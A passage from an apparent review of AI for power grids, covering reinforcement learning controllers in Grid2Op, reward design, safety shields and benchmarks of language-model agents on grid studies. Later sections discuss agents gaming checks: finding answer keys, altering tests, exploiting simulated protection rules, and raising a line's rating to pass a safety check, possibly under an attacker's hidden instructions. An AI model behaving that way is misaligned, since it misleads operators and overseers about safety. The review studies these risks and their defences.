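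The lower layers also protect different things. A relay protects its own line, even if customers lose power as a result. In the town with two lines carrying 105 MW each, a relay that opens one line leaves the other carrying 210 MW, more than twice its limit, and the town soon loses all supply. Load shedding can stop such a collapse, but only by deliberately causing a smaller blackout.

A learning controller can also use up the protection it relies on. If it is rewarded for low cost, it may use idle reserve and spare line capacity unless hard limits protect them. A battery whose stored energy has all been sold cannot respond when frequency falls, even if the proof for its frequency controller is sound.

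## Simulated grids: how learning controllers perform and where they fail

Proofs about learned controllers mostly cover fast, continuous control or a single dispatch decision, rather than weeks of switching decisions in which a harmless action at noon can leave the grid vulnerable by evening. Researchers study that problem in simulators, where a controller can cause thousands of blackouts without hurting anyone. On a grid of 14 substations, the best controllers now keep the power on for nearly all of a simulated month. On grids of 36 and 118 substations, controllers trained with standard learning methods do so for less than a third of the month on average, and more successful controllers rely heavily on search and on rules written by engineers.

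### The simulator and its rules

Most of this research uses Grid2Op, a free simulator from RTE, the French transmission system operator. RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to test whether reinforcement learning could make better use of topology actions. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the competitions and adds new experiments.

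The simulation advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the controller receives the loading of every line, the output of every generator, the demand at every load and the position of every switch. It can do nothing, connect or disconnect a line, or move equipment between a substation's two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and loads connect. Later versions also let it redispatch generators, curtail wind and solar, and use batteries. By default, the controller may change only one substation and one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same element again.

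The simulator then calculates the new power flows. A line that stays overloaded for more than two or three steps disconnects automatically and cannot be reconnected for another ten steps. The run ends in failure if any load or generator is cut off from the grid. The simulator balances supply with demand and controls voltage, so the controller's main task is to manage congestion.

The problem is difficult because there are so many choices. In a substation with four lines, two generators and one load, each of the seven elements can connect to either of two busbars, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Swapping the busbars changes nothing electrically, so only 64 are distinct. Seven of these would cut off generators or loads by leaving them on a busbar with no line, so 57 remain. The count roughly doubles with every added element, so a substation with 17 elements has about 65,000 arrangements.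 Van der Sar and colleagues count 178 substation actions on the 14-substation grid, 66,810 on the 36-substation grid and 72,957 on the version of the 118-substation grid used in 2022.

The competition score runs from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, and getting through the scenario safely scores 80. The last 20 points are for reducing energy losses as far as an ideal controller could.

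### Who won, and with what

| Competition | Substations | New difficulty | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Topology actions only, for one month | Two winners, both using reinforcement learning |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance | Reinforcement learning with a network shaped like the grid |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Attacks on lines; more renewables | A neural network proposes actions and a simulation picks the safest |
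| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to a human operator | Written rules, a network based on the 2020 winner, and emergency measures |
| 2022 | 118 | 40% renewables, batteries | Tree search, with an optimiser for redispatch |
| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of 2022 | Reinforcement learning, with an optimiser for redispatch |

The winning methods relied less on learning alone as the grids grew. One of the 2019 winners chose actions using only a trained neural network. The other simulated the network's few highest-ranked actions before choosing one, and most later entrants did the same. All the solutions that van der Sar and colleagues compare also use rules written by people. The most common rule is to take no action unless the load on the most heavily loaded line exceeds a threshold, on average 93% of the line's limit. Other rules reconnect lines as soon as possible, or return substations to their normal layout once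 the grid is safe.

Several teams did well with almost no learning. In the 118-substation contest of summer 2020, a program that simulated 200 preselected actions came second. The runner-up in 2021 simulated 208 actions and chose the one that left the lowest maximum loading, although it used a neural network to help decide when to raise an alarm. In 2022, the second-placed team could not improve on its brute-force search with reinforcement learning, so it entered the search. The third-placed team's program drew 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch whenever the grid was in danger and used the best one.

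Van der Sar and colleagues ran this comparison on the 14-substation grid. Their "greedy" program, which simulates every permitted action one step ahead and takes the best, completed all the test scenarios. A controller trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most popular learning method in the field, completed 78.6%. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On its 14-substation grid, a greedy search and the paper's own learning controller each kept the grid running for an average of 2,017 steps, compared with 1,679 for PPO and 1.6 (about eight minutes) for random actions.

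The main argument for learning is therefore speed. In the survey's tests, the greedy program took about 370 milliseconds per decision and PPO about two, but the greedy program was choosing among only 133 actions. If its time grew in proportion to the number of actions, searching the 66,810 on the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes. Repeating the search for the loss of each of that grid's 59 lines, as the N-1 rule requires, would take about three hours. Faster computers and parallel calculation would shorten this, and so would using a trained network to narrow the list of actions first. Westerbeck and colleagues' topology optimiser saves time by searching on a simplified grid model.

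### Simulated attacks on lines

In summer 2020, the organisers added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. The outages represent storms, equipment faults and sabotage. They test whether a controller leaves enough spare capacity to survive a loss it could not foresee.

One response was to choose actions with such losses in mind. For one entry, a program originally searched for the best actions on an intact grid and kept 208 for the controller to learn from. The revised version simulated each action together with the loss of each line on a list, and preferred actions that remained safe. This enlarged the set to 508 actions and raised the score from 46.9 to 49.1. The improvement is small, and the score is still far below the 80 points for getting through safely.

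Training against attacks can also make a controller worse at ordinary operation. Van der Sar and colleagues trained one set of PPO controllers on an undisturbed grid and another with an opponent that attacked power lines. The second set did slightly better under attack, but it completed only 35.4% of scenarios on the undisturbed grid, compared with 78.6% for the first set. The training settings also differed somewhat between the two sets, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap.

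The 2021 competition tested whether a controller could recognise that it was about to fail. The controller could raise an alarm meant for a human operator. It gained points if the alarm came a reasonable time before a blackout, and more if it named the correct area out of three. A limit on alarms discouraged constant warnings. No person responded to the alarms, so the contest measured whether the warnings were timely but not what an operator could have done with them.

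These attacks are also limited to removing lines, and the controller still receives correct measurements of everything that remains. They don't test how it would respond to an intruder who falsified those measurements. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing random opponents with exhaustive checks of every outage, or with attackers designed to exploit the particular controller under test.

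### What the controller is rewarded for

A blackout is a rare and late signal, so designers usually add rewards for keeping the grid in good condition along the way. A common one adds up the spare capacity on all the lines:

reward = Σ (1 − ρ²) over all lines, with overloaded lines counting as zero

where ρ is a line's loading as a share of its limit. The formula looks sensible, but a sum lets one line's spare capacity make up for another's overload. Suppose that one layout of a three-line grid loads each line to 0.7. The reward is 3 × 0.51 = 1.53. A second layout loads two lines to 0.3 and the third to 1.05. Its reward is 2 × 0.91 + 0 = 1.82, so the controller earns more for the layout with an overload. Designers often add a penalty for a blackout, but the controller then has to learn that the overload may lead to one.

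Another popular reward depends only on the most heavily loaded line. In one version, the reward is 2 − ρ when that line's loading, ρ, is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ otherwise. The first layout then scores 1.3 and the second −0.1, which is the right order. However, relieving the second most heavily loaded line does not increase the reward.

Other designs reward low energy losses or mix several aims. One entry from 2020 weighted operating costs at 30, avoiding overloads at 200, staying near the normal layout at 20 and spare capacity at 3. The simplest design gives one point for every step the grid survives and nothing when it fails.

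### Tree search on the 14-substation grid

In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026), Zetto, Schäfer and Huang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared these rewards in a controller modelled on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. They used 1,004 scenarios, each lasting up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. They also tested simpler methods on the same grid, including a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the action with the highest value.

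| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of 8,064 | Standard deviation across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 89 | 1.1% | not given |
| Doing nothing | 847 | 10.5% | not given |
| PPO, redispatch only | 1,670 | 20.7% | not given |
| PPO, topology actions | 3,250 | 40.3% | not given |
| PPO, trained in stages | 4,130 | 51.2% | not given |
| PPO with tuned rewards and added rules | 7,403 | 91.8% | 1,372 |
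| Tree search, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% | 1,323 |
| Tree search, survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% | 515 |

The DQN did much worse than doing nothing, failing after about seven and a half hours when the untouched grid lasted almost three days. A healthy grid needs no switching for most of the day, and a poorly trained controller that keeps switching can break it. Marchesini and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their DQN survived 7% of the month on a 14-substation grid, and 86% once they added a rule to take no action while every line was below 95% of its limit.

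Tree search looks further ahead than the greedy program. It begins when a line passes 98% of its limit. The program picks an action and simulates the grid with no further intervention until a line passes that threshold again. It can then branch from that state by trying further actions. If no line passes the threshold for long enough after an action, the program marks the branch as a recovery. It stops after finding enough recoveries or after 250 simulations, then takes the first action on the branch where the grid survived longest.

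With 203 actions available at every branching point, the program cannot try every sequence. It decides where to look next by choosing the action with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

Q is the average reward that the action has earned so far. P is a neural network's prior estimate of how promising the action is, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose two actions both have P = 0.5, and c = 0.4. The program has tried the first eight times, with an average reward of 0.8, and the second once, with a reward of 0.6. The first scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 3/9 = 0.87 and the second 0.6 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.90, so the program tries the second again. If that action earns 0.6 once more, its score falls to 0.81 and the program returns to the first. Weak actions get a few trials, and strong ones get most of them. The network later trains on the actions that the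 search selected, which improves its estimates.

This method can catch mistakes that a one-step safety shield misses, such as opening a line shortly before demand rises, but only if the simulated future is accurate. On a real grid, the simulated demand and wind would have to come from forecasts.

The choice of reward made a large difference. With the survival reward, tree search lasted 7,937 steps, compared with 7,486 for the original reward, which penalises high loading and disconnected lines. It lasted 6,705 steps with a reward for low energy losses, although training ran out of time, and only 4,484 with the mixture of four aims. Zetto and colleagues argue that the search already selects the branch that survives longest, so other aims only interfere with it. This is plausible, but survival was also the measure of success, which gives a controller trained on it an advantage. The survival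 reward also scores a grid with half-loaded lines the same as one with a line at 99% of its limit, which probably could not withstand another outage.

Two further results suggest that search contributed more to performance than learning did. A version with no guidance from a neural network lasted 7,220 steps, about as long as the guided version's 7,250, and needed less training. Controllers that received only the line loadings learned faster than those that received every measurement, and ended up performing at least as well. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in search and physical rules than in the learned policy. Their tree search needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the best PPO controller.

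### Average survival and completed scenarios

Zetto and colleagues describe 98.43% survival as "effectively solving" the benchmark. The figure is the average share of the month that the controller survived, which is higher than the share of months it completed because a run that fails on day 20 still counts for 20 days. In the survey's test, the PPO controller survived 87.3% of all steps but completed only 78.6% of scenarios.

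The Karlsruhe paper does not give a completion rate, but its figures set an upper limit on one. Let m be the average number of steps lost and s the standard deviation. Whatever the pattern of failures, the share of scenarios that end early is at least

m² / (m² + s²)

For the best controller, m is 8,064 − 7,937 = 127 and s is 515, which gives 0.057. At least 6% of scenarios ended in failure, or about six of the 101 in the test. This is an estimate because the published values are averages over four training runs. For the best PPO controller, the same calculation gives at least 19%. A real grid that failed in 6% of months would collapse about once every year and a half.

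The 98.43% may also overstate performance somewhat, because it averages each run's best result during training and so partly reflects luck in when the researchers measured. According to the text, they tested on scenarios held out from training, but the caption to the results calls them training scenarios. If the caption is right, the figure is weak evidence of performance on new data. The study also leaves out the greedy search, which had completed every scenario in the survey's tests on a 14-substation grid.

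### A shield under stress

Malik tested whether a one-step safety shield helps a learned controller survive a sudden outage. The experiment compared a "flat" policy that acts directly and a two-level policy in which the upper level sets goals, each with and without the shield. Each run lasted at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours.

On the 14-substation grid, Malik removed a line in each of 20 runs. The flat policy survived for 50 steps on average. With a shield, it survived for 158 steps, and the shield blocked about 24 actions per run. The two-level policy with a shield completed all 200 steps, and the shield blocked less than one action per run.

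In the shielded flat runs, the highest line loading still averaged 1.14, even though the shield was set to reject any action that would take a line above 0.98. The shield replaced rejected actions with doing nothing, which may itself leave a line overloaded after an outage.

Malik then tested the controllers, without retraining, on the grid from the 2021 competition, which van der Sar and colleagues list with 36 substations. The test was too easy to distinguish between the designs, although Malik presents it as evidence that a two-level design with a shield carries over to unfamiliar grids. All four variants survived all 200 steps, including the flat policy with no shield. That policy's peak loading was 0.88, nearly the same as the full design's 0.87. The two-level policy without a shield came closest to the limit, at 0.98.

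It is also unclear how much the controllers contributed to the results. According to the appendix, they could only disconnect a single line or do nothing, and Malik did not test a controller that always does nothing. On the Karlsruhe team's 14-substation grid, such a controller lasted more than four times as long as these runs. This is a single-author study with 5 to 30 runs per test, and the paper still contains an instruction to replace its placeholder figures. The outage results justify repeating the experiment on a larger scale, but they are weak evidence for using the design.

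Small tests are common in this field. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses a language model to guide a learning controller and tests the controller on the 36-substation grid in ten runs of three days each. A controller that fails in one run in 20 has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

### Larger grids and shared control

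Competition entries are hard to compare because each team chose its own inputs, actions and rewards. The RL2Grid benchmark gives every method the same ones, and each run lasts a simulated month. Marchesini and colleagues built it with staff from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and Britain's system operator. They tested three standard methods, DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), with and without simple operating rules.

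| Grid | Best result without rules | Best result with rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 substations, with attacks | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with attacks and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The figures are average shares of the month survived. These tests used the easiest setting, in which the controllers had only 50 actions available, all of which had been selected because they tended to keep the grid running. On the 36-substation grid, even the best controller failed after about eight days on average. Controllers that used redispatch instead of topology actions did no better, and their best result on any grid was 0.25.

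Success on a small grid is weak evidence of success on a larger one, since PPO with the same simple rule fell from 0.99 on 14 substations to 0.17 on 36. These results do not rule out learning on large grids, because Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours on ordinary processors and tested basic methods rather than the elaborate combinations that won competitions.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained a version of PPO with explicit safety limits, which raises its penalty for overloads and lost load for as long as they continue. Even on a grid of 14 substations, it performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than the version without these limits. They suspect that the penalties made the task too hard to learn. The result is practical evidence for enforcing limits outside the learned policy.

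A successor benchmark, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), divides the grid among several controllers, as real grids are divided among control areas. On the 118-substation grid, 11 controllers share the switching. Depending on the setting, each receives data about the whole grid or only about its own area and the lines that lead out of it. The possible actions are split very unevenly, with 65,706 for one controller with five substations and 52 for a neighbour with six. Current methods struggled on this benchmark too. With only local data, a controller can relieve a line in its own area by pushing power onto one that it has no data about.

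### Voltage control on a model of New England

Learned voltage control has produced better results, but under easier conditions. Diao, Wang and colleagues reported promising results from tens of thousands of scenarios on a 14-bus grid in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Thayer and Overbye tested grids of up to 500 buses in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) and concluded that the method did not yet consistently beat conventional ones.

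A team that included staff of ISO New England, the system operator for six US states, tested the idea on the operator's own grid model. All of the tests were simulations, despite the title of the team's paper, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The full model has about 21,000 buses, or about 1,200 once those separated only by circuit breakers are merged.

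The team trained a controller on 20 outages of one or two elements, then tested it on 10 different outages in 5,000 scenarios. It brought all voltages back within limits in a single step in every scenario. The team also trained controllers for a smaller grid of 200 buses, using a model in which the electrical properties of every line were wrong by up to 20%. When tested on the correct model, these controllers still corrected the voltages, but with somewhat higher energy losses.

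In a further test on the 200-bus grid, the reward covered only voltage, and the controller changed the settings of all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. The reward ignored the wear that each change causes, which is why operators prefer to make few. When the team added a bonus for every transformer left unchanged, the number of changes fell as the bonus grew.

The perfect score on the New England model is encouraging, but each scenario ended once the controller had corrected a set of bad voltages. It never had to deal with the later effects of its actions, as a controller in Grid2Op does. Shi and colleagues also did not report how a conventional optimiser performed on the same cases, so it is hard to judge how difficult they were. They left the move from simulation to operation for future work, and no live trial of the controller appears to have been published since.

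### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op calculates a steady state every five minutes and does not simulate what happens between steps. It therefore leaves out the events that decide, within seconds, whether a grid survives the loss of a power station. It also leaves out disturbances during a change of layout. These disturbances matter more when switching is frequent, as Han and colleagues note, and these controllers offer frequent switching.

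Protection is much simpler in simulation than on a real grid, where each relay has its own settings. A simulated line disconnects after a fixed number of overloaded steps, or immediately if the overload is extreme. A controller can learn to exploit this rule, for instance by leaving a line overloaded for ten minutes because it won't disconnect until the fifteenth. Marchesini and colleagues note that real operators do everything they can to prevent the overheating this causes.

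Grid2Op gives controllers complete and correct measurements, whereas a control room has to work with failed sensors, late readings and switches whose recorded position is wrong. The New England tests covered errors in the grid model, not errors in live data.

The simulated market does not react to the controller either, because demand and planned generation follow synthetic series fixed before the run begins. If a real controller regularly relieved a line by curtailing the same wind farm, the owner might change its bids or install a battery, which would alter the conditions under which the controller operates.

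Real grids are also much larger, with hundreds or thousands of buses, and their substations are more varied. Grid2Op normally gives every substation two busbars and lets any element connect to either, which many real substations do not allow. The reduced New England model has the opposite limitation. It merges the buses on either side of a breaker, which removes the switching choices inside substations. Another gap is wear on circuit breakers. Han and colleagues put a breaker's life at tens of thousands of operations, and a breaker that switched every hour would use up nearly 9,000 a year.

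In some respects, however, the simulator is harsher than reality. A run in Grid2Op ends as soon as one load loses its connection, whereas a real operator can cut off one district to save the rest of the grid and reconnect that district an hour later. Unlike a simulated controller, a real operator can also telephone a neighbouring control room or ask a power station to delay its maintenance.

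## Tests of language-model agents on grid work

Unlike the controllers in Grid2Op, which choose from a fixed list of actions, a language-model agent starts from a request in ordinary words and has to work out which calculations to run. This suits it more to engineering studies than to control within seconds. California's system operator, for example, has tried such software for reviewing planned outages. With proper tools, the best current agents answer nearly all single-study questions correctly. Simple conventional programs beat agents in tests of harder work, such as searching for dangerous combinations of outages, but those tests have mostly used older or smaller models.

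### From a request to a proposed action

A language model only produces text, so another program has to connect it to the grid software. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. Each prompt contains the task, the permitted tools and the results so far. The model replies with one fixed-format command that names a tool and its inputs. The connecting program checks the command, runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. The cycle repeats until the model submits its report or runs out of turns.

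Suppose an engineer asks for a redispatch that keeps line 12 from overloading at 18:00 and respects the N-1 rule. The line's limit is 500 MW, and it will carry 540 MW without a redispatch. If a neighbouring line fails, another 80 MW will move onto it, so it should carry no more than 420 MW beforehand. Moving 1 MW of output from plant A to plant B takes 0.5 MW off the line. The 80 MW and 0.5 MW figures would vary somewhat on a real grid. The line needs 120 MW of relief, so the correct shift is 240 MW.

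| Step | What should happen | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent loads the grid model for 18:00 and finds line 12 | It loads another hour, or a line with a similar name |
| Plan | It decides to calculate normal flows, simulate outages and then test a redispatch | It leaves out the outages and aims for 500 MW |
| Solver call | The power-flow solver returns 540 MW normally and 620 MW after the outage | The agent enters megawatts where the solver expects units of 100 MW |
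| Reading of results | The agent notes an excess of 120 MW in the worst case | The solver finds no solution, and the agent reads figures left from an earlier run |
| Proposed action | Plant A produces 240 MW less and plant B 240 MW more | The agent shifts only 120 MW, forgetting that the line feels half of it |
| Re-check | The solver returns 420 MW normally and 500 MW after the outage | The agent tests the original case again, without the change |

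Running a new simulation catches some of these errors. With a shift of only 120 MW, for example, it would show the line still carrying 560 MW after the outage. But if the agent loaded the wrong hour at the start, its proposal can pass every later check, because all of them use the same wrong model.

### Scores with and without a solver

Language models are poor at solving the grid's equations themselves. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested three models on 50 versions of a power-flow problem with only three buses. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), came within 5% of the correct values in 54% of cases. Newer models without tools also struggle.

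The broadest evidence on recent models comes from a company testing its own product. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, collected 519 tasks from eight published benchmarks, on grids of 4 to 9,241 buses. Each task has one numerical answer. Full marks also require evidence that the agent ran the right study on the right version of the grid, because a correct number can come from memory or a lucky guess:

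score = 0.25 × closeness + 0.25 × correct answer + 0.5 × correct answer with verified work

The table gives average scores in per cent, along with results for two of the benchmarks. PFBench tests power flow after changes in demand, and ProOPF tests whether a model can turn a written request into an optimisation problem.

| System | Tools | All eight benchmarks | PFBench (18 tasks) | ProOPF (19 tasks) | Passes on grids above 2,000 buses (109 tasks) |
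|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | None | 28.3 | 24.4 | 35.5 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 sol | None | 40.8 | 45.5 | 31.6 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Python | 85.4 | 94.5 | 63.8 | 74 |
| Codex CLI, using GPT-6.1 sol | Python | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Power-Agent | Python, a power-flow library and written procedures | 99.4 | 100 | 100 | 106 |
| Grid Studio, the company's product | Established solvers | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 108 |

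GPT-6.1 sol scored 41% alone and 99% when it could write and run programs. Fable 5.1 scored low partly because it declined 115 tasks and reached the reply limit on 170. Claude Code and Power-Agent used the same underlying model, so the 14-point difference between them shows the value of giving an agent an established power-flow library. Power-Agent called its dedicated grid tools on only 46 tasks and mostly wrote its own code around the library.

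Grid Studio's lead over the best alternatives is small, and the company had advantages in the test. When a benchmark required a study that its tools did not cover, the company extended the tools and ran the benchmark again. Grid Studio's median time per task was 13.9 seconds, against 16.8 for Power-Agent, but its figure excludes an average of 6.7 seconds for starting its solvers.

These tasks are also much shorter than real studies. Codex CLI passed about 95.6% of the 519 tasks, missing 23. If a connection study needed ten such calculations and errors were independent, Codex CLI would have a 36% chance of making at least one mistake. Grid Studio, which missed three tasks, would have about a 6% chance.

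In a separate test, Huang and colleagues asked their agent to design the grid reinforcements for five new projects. Without an optimiser, its designs cleared every overload the projects caused but cost far more than necessary. For a 700 MW project on a 118-bus grid, the agent's design averaged $395 million, compared with $166 million with the optimiser. Across the five studies, using the optimiser cut costs by 33% to 67%.

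*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers a wider range of engineering, with 41 kinds of task that include relay settings, battery schedules and fault location. A program grades each answer by recalculating the physics, and the agent's explanation doesn't affect the score. In June 2026, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 0.97 out of 1 on the public tasks and 0.995 on newly generated ones. Four cheaper or open models scored between 0.66 and 0.93 in one agent program and between 0.44 and 0.85 in another, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Earlier tests were less strict. The benchmark described in *Elecbench PESGM2025 Poster* (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4, on 1,371 dispatch problems, but graded the answers largely as text, according to Trashchenkov.

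### Searching, restoring supply and interpreting vague requests

An agent that misses a dangerous outage can lead an operator to believe the grid is secure. Mylonas and colleagues call an unsupported claim that the grid is secure "false-safe". They tested agents for this risk on a 39-bus grid with 46 lines and transformers, which has 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous outages. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst.

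On average, GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs of lines. A short script that simulated the pairs whose lines were already most heavily loaded found 52%. Three smaller language models reported between 1% and 8%, which was about what random choice would find, or less. The agents could also have tried a redispatch to reduce the danger, but none did.

A computer could check all 1,035 pairs on a grid this small, but a grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million pairs, so searching selectively matters. Newer agents' perfect scores on the 519-task suite do not show that they can do this, because Huang and colleagues replaced the search for double outages with 15 questions about single outages for that suite.

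*ProOPF* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a different skill, using 121 requests that experts prepared at four levels. Level 1 states exact changes, such as a 10% rise in demand at one bus. Level 2 describes a situation, such as a heatwave, and the model must infer which limits change and in which direction. Level 3 gives exact numbers but requires a new type of constraint or goal. Level 4 requires the model both to infer changes from a description and to add a new type of constraint or goal.

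The best of six models from 2025, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 37%. It solved 94% of level 1, 7% of level 2 and 31% of level 3. No model solved anything at level 4. Missing guidance was part of the difficulty. When the prompt included sample programs and advice on translating descriptions into parameters, GPT-5.2 rose from 7% to 27% on level 2 and from zero to 27% on level 4. Codex CLI later scored 100%, but on only 19 of the 121 requests, and Huang and colleagues restored missing details in six of them. It is therefore still uncertain how well current agents handle vague requests.

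Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, tested agents on restoring supply after a fault on a local network. Switches have already isolated the damaged section, and the agent must reconnect customers through other lines, using incomplete and sometimes contradictory reports. The main measure is

regret = (agent's outage cost − lowest known cost) / (cost of doing nothing − lowest known cost)

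so 0 matches the best known plan and 1 is no better than doing nothing. Five models made 78,750 attempts in all. In the main test of 800 cases, every model matched the best plan in at least half its attempts. In its worst 5%, however, each recovered less than a fifth of the possible benefit. With noisy reports, the best language model had an average regret of 0.089, compared with 0.054 for an idealised version of the standard restoration method.

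The models were small (3 to 24 billion parameters) and released in 2024 and early 2025, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do. The safety results are still useful because a separate guard simulated each proposed connection before allowing it. The guard rejected 15,706 actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit. But it had complete data on the simulated network, which no guard on a real network would have.

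Most of these tests cover steady conditions, not the seconds after a fault, although Trashchenkov includes a few short stability calculations. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) provides tests for studies of what happens just after a fault, and describes agent work in this area as still at an early stage.

### Language models that help train a controller

A language model can also help train a reinforcement learning controller, which then works without it. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, from March 2026, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B reviews switching actions that earned a low reward. In one case, three lines along the same route were at 143%, 138% and 112% of their limits, and the controller had chosen to switch a line elsewhere. The language model proposed moving two other lines to different busbars. This proposal earned a higher reward in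 the simulator, and the controller learned from both attempts.

The table shows the share of time steps with at least one violation. The "physics rule" replaces the language model with a program that simulates a few plausible corrections and keeps the best.

| Grid and type of violation | Learning alone | With physics rule | With language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 substations, overload | 2.49% | 0.45% | 0.82% |
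| 36 substations, voltage | 7.07% | 3.99% | 1.44% |
| 118 substations, overload | 1.03% | 0.94% | 0.42% |
| 118 substations, voltage | 4.34% | 4.98% | 1.73% |

The language model outperformed the physics rule in three of the four comparisons. The gain over learning alone is harder to interpret because the assisted controller also had a component for estimating safety costs, and no comparison tested that component by itself. Training took 35 hours instead of 5. The assisted controller still kept the larger grid running for only about 30 hours on average.

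In a November 2026 paper, Tu and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 to score a dispatch controller's decisions during training. They measured the share of operating limits broken at each step. On a 30-bus grid, this share fell from 7.41% to 4.26% with the language model's scores, and to 2.53% when experts corrected questionable scores. On a 118-bus grid, the corresponding figures were 9.61%, 9.33% and 8.29%. The drop from 9.61% to 9.33% was well within the variation between test results, and the final controller on that grid still broke more than 30 limits at a typical step. The experts were needed partly because the language model sometimes underrated severe violations, which would have taught the controller to tolerate them.

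### How agents fail and which remedies worked

Some agents invent equipment or software commands. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) set 100 exercises, each with three successive requests. A general-purpose model without help failed them all. It often guessed device names and misused the simulator's commands, and none of its programs ran. A version with extracts from the manual, worked examples and a list of the equipment in the grid model passed them all. The list removed the need to guess names. For some requests, however, this version filled in a prepared template instead of using the language model, so part of the improvement came from the templates.

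Wrong units and parameters are harder to catch. Trashchenkov found a fault current a thousand times too small, battery schedules that exceeded the storage limits, and a wrong conclusion about whether a plant would stay connected during a fault. A fixed command format can reject text where the solver needs a number, but it accepts a number of the wrong size. Catching that error requires a range check or an independent calculation.

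Agents also ignore or forget instructions. One of the smaller models in the double-outage test, Command-R, found 13% of the worst pairs on average but submitted a report in only one of eight runs. In *PFAgent*, a model with extra training on the simulator handled 85% of first requests correctly but only 66% of third requests, partly because it lost earlier changes to the grid. Repeating the accumulated changes in every prompt helped prevent this.

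An agent can give a plausible answer even when its calculation failed or was never run. These benchmarks do not report how often agents answer after a solver run fails, but the 519-task suite has related evidence. On 71 tasks that required rebuilding a published state of the grid, GPT-6.1 sol without tools gave the right answer 21 times, but only three answers had work that passed verification. Ordinary grading would have accepted all 21. Huang and colleagues address the problem in their own agent by replaying its solver calls and checking which grid each one used.

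Researchers have paid less attention to whether agents give consistent answers when a test is repeated. Trashchenkov ran each configuration once, so the scores do not measure how much an agent's answers vary. Small changes in wording can also affect results. In the three-bus test, putting the same problem into a more structured format tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error. In *FLARE*, shortening the instructions made one small model much worse and another slightly better. A utility would therefore need to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

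Huang and colleagues tested their agent and Claude Code on 45 questions about British grid regulation, which the company wrote itself. Both answered every question correctly, but Huang and colleagues' agent cited 97% of the right evidence and Claude Code cited 86%. More complete citations make it quicker for an engineer to check the answers.

### Do agents game the checks?

An agent that can run programs may be able to find the answer key or alter the test. Trashchenkov warns that telling an agent not to cheat does not prevent it, so the test environment must make cheating impossible. Trashchenkov's own benchmark does not fully meet this standard, because an agent could still search the computer for the grading program. Huang and colleagues ran coding agents in sealed containers with no answer key or internet access. They also audited the regulation tests in which agents could open files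 and found that no agent had read the key. None of these papers reports an agent cheating on a grid benchmark, but few of the researchers describe checking for it.

Developers can also fit an agent too closely to a test. In a larger set of 164 *PFAgent* exercises, the pass rate rose from 61% to 100% after the developers added rules based on the agent's failures. In nearly all those failures, the commands were right in substance but the grader rejected them. The developers measured the improvement on the same exercises, so much of it may reflect a better match with the grader rather than better engineering.

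The grading program can be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents correctly located a fault in the same section of a network, but the program marked them all wrong because it contained an error about which sensors would detect the fault. Its self-test missed the error because the reference solution used the same code.

On a working grid, the equivalent of a grader is the safety check that decides whether an action may proceed. An agent that can edit the grid model could pass this check by raising a line's rating instead of reducing the flow. It might do this because of a mistake, a learned shortcut or an attacker's hidden instructions. The replay method in the 519-task suite guards against this by failing any run that makes a change the task did not require. A control room could apply the same rule by giving the agent read-only access to line ratings and other limits.

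## AI in real control rooms: forecasts, recommendations and first closed loops

Control rooms have so far given AI the jobs in which people can most easily catch its mistakes. Forecasting models run every day, and a few operators are trying software that reviews requests or recommends actions. There is very little published evidence of a learned controller acting on a transmission grid without a person's approval, even for the best-known attempt, a voltage controller installed in the Chinese province of Jiangsu in 2019.

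### Weather models, satellites and probabilities

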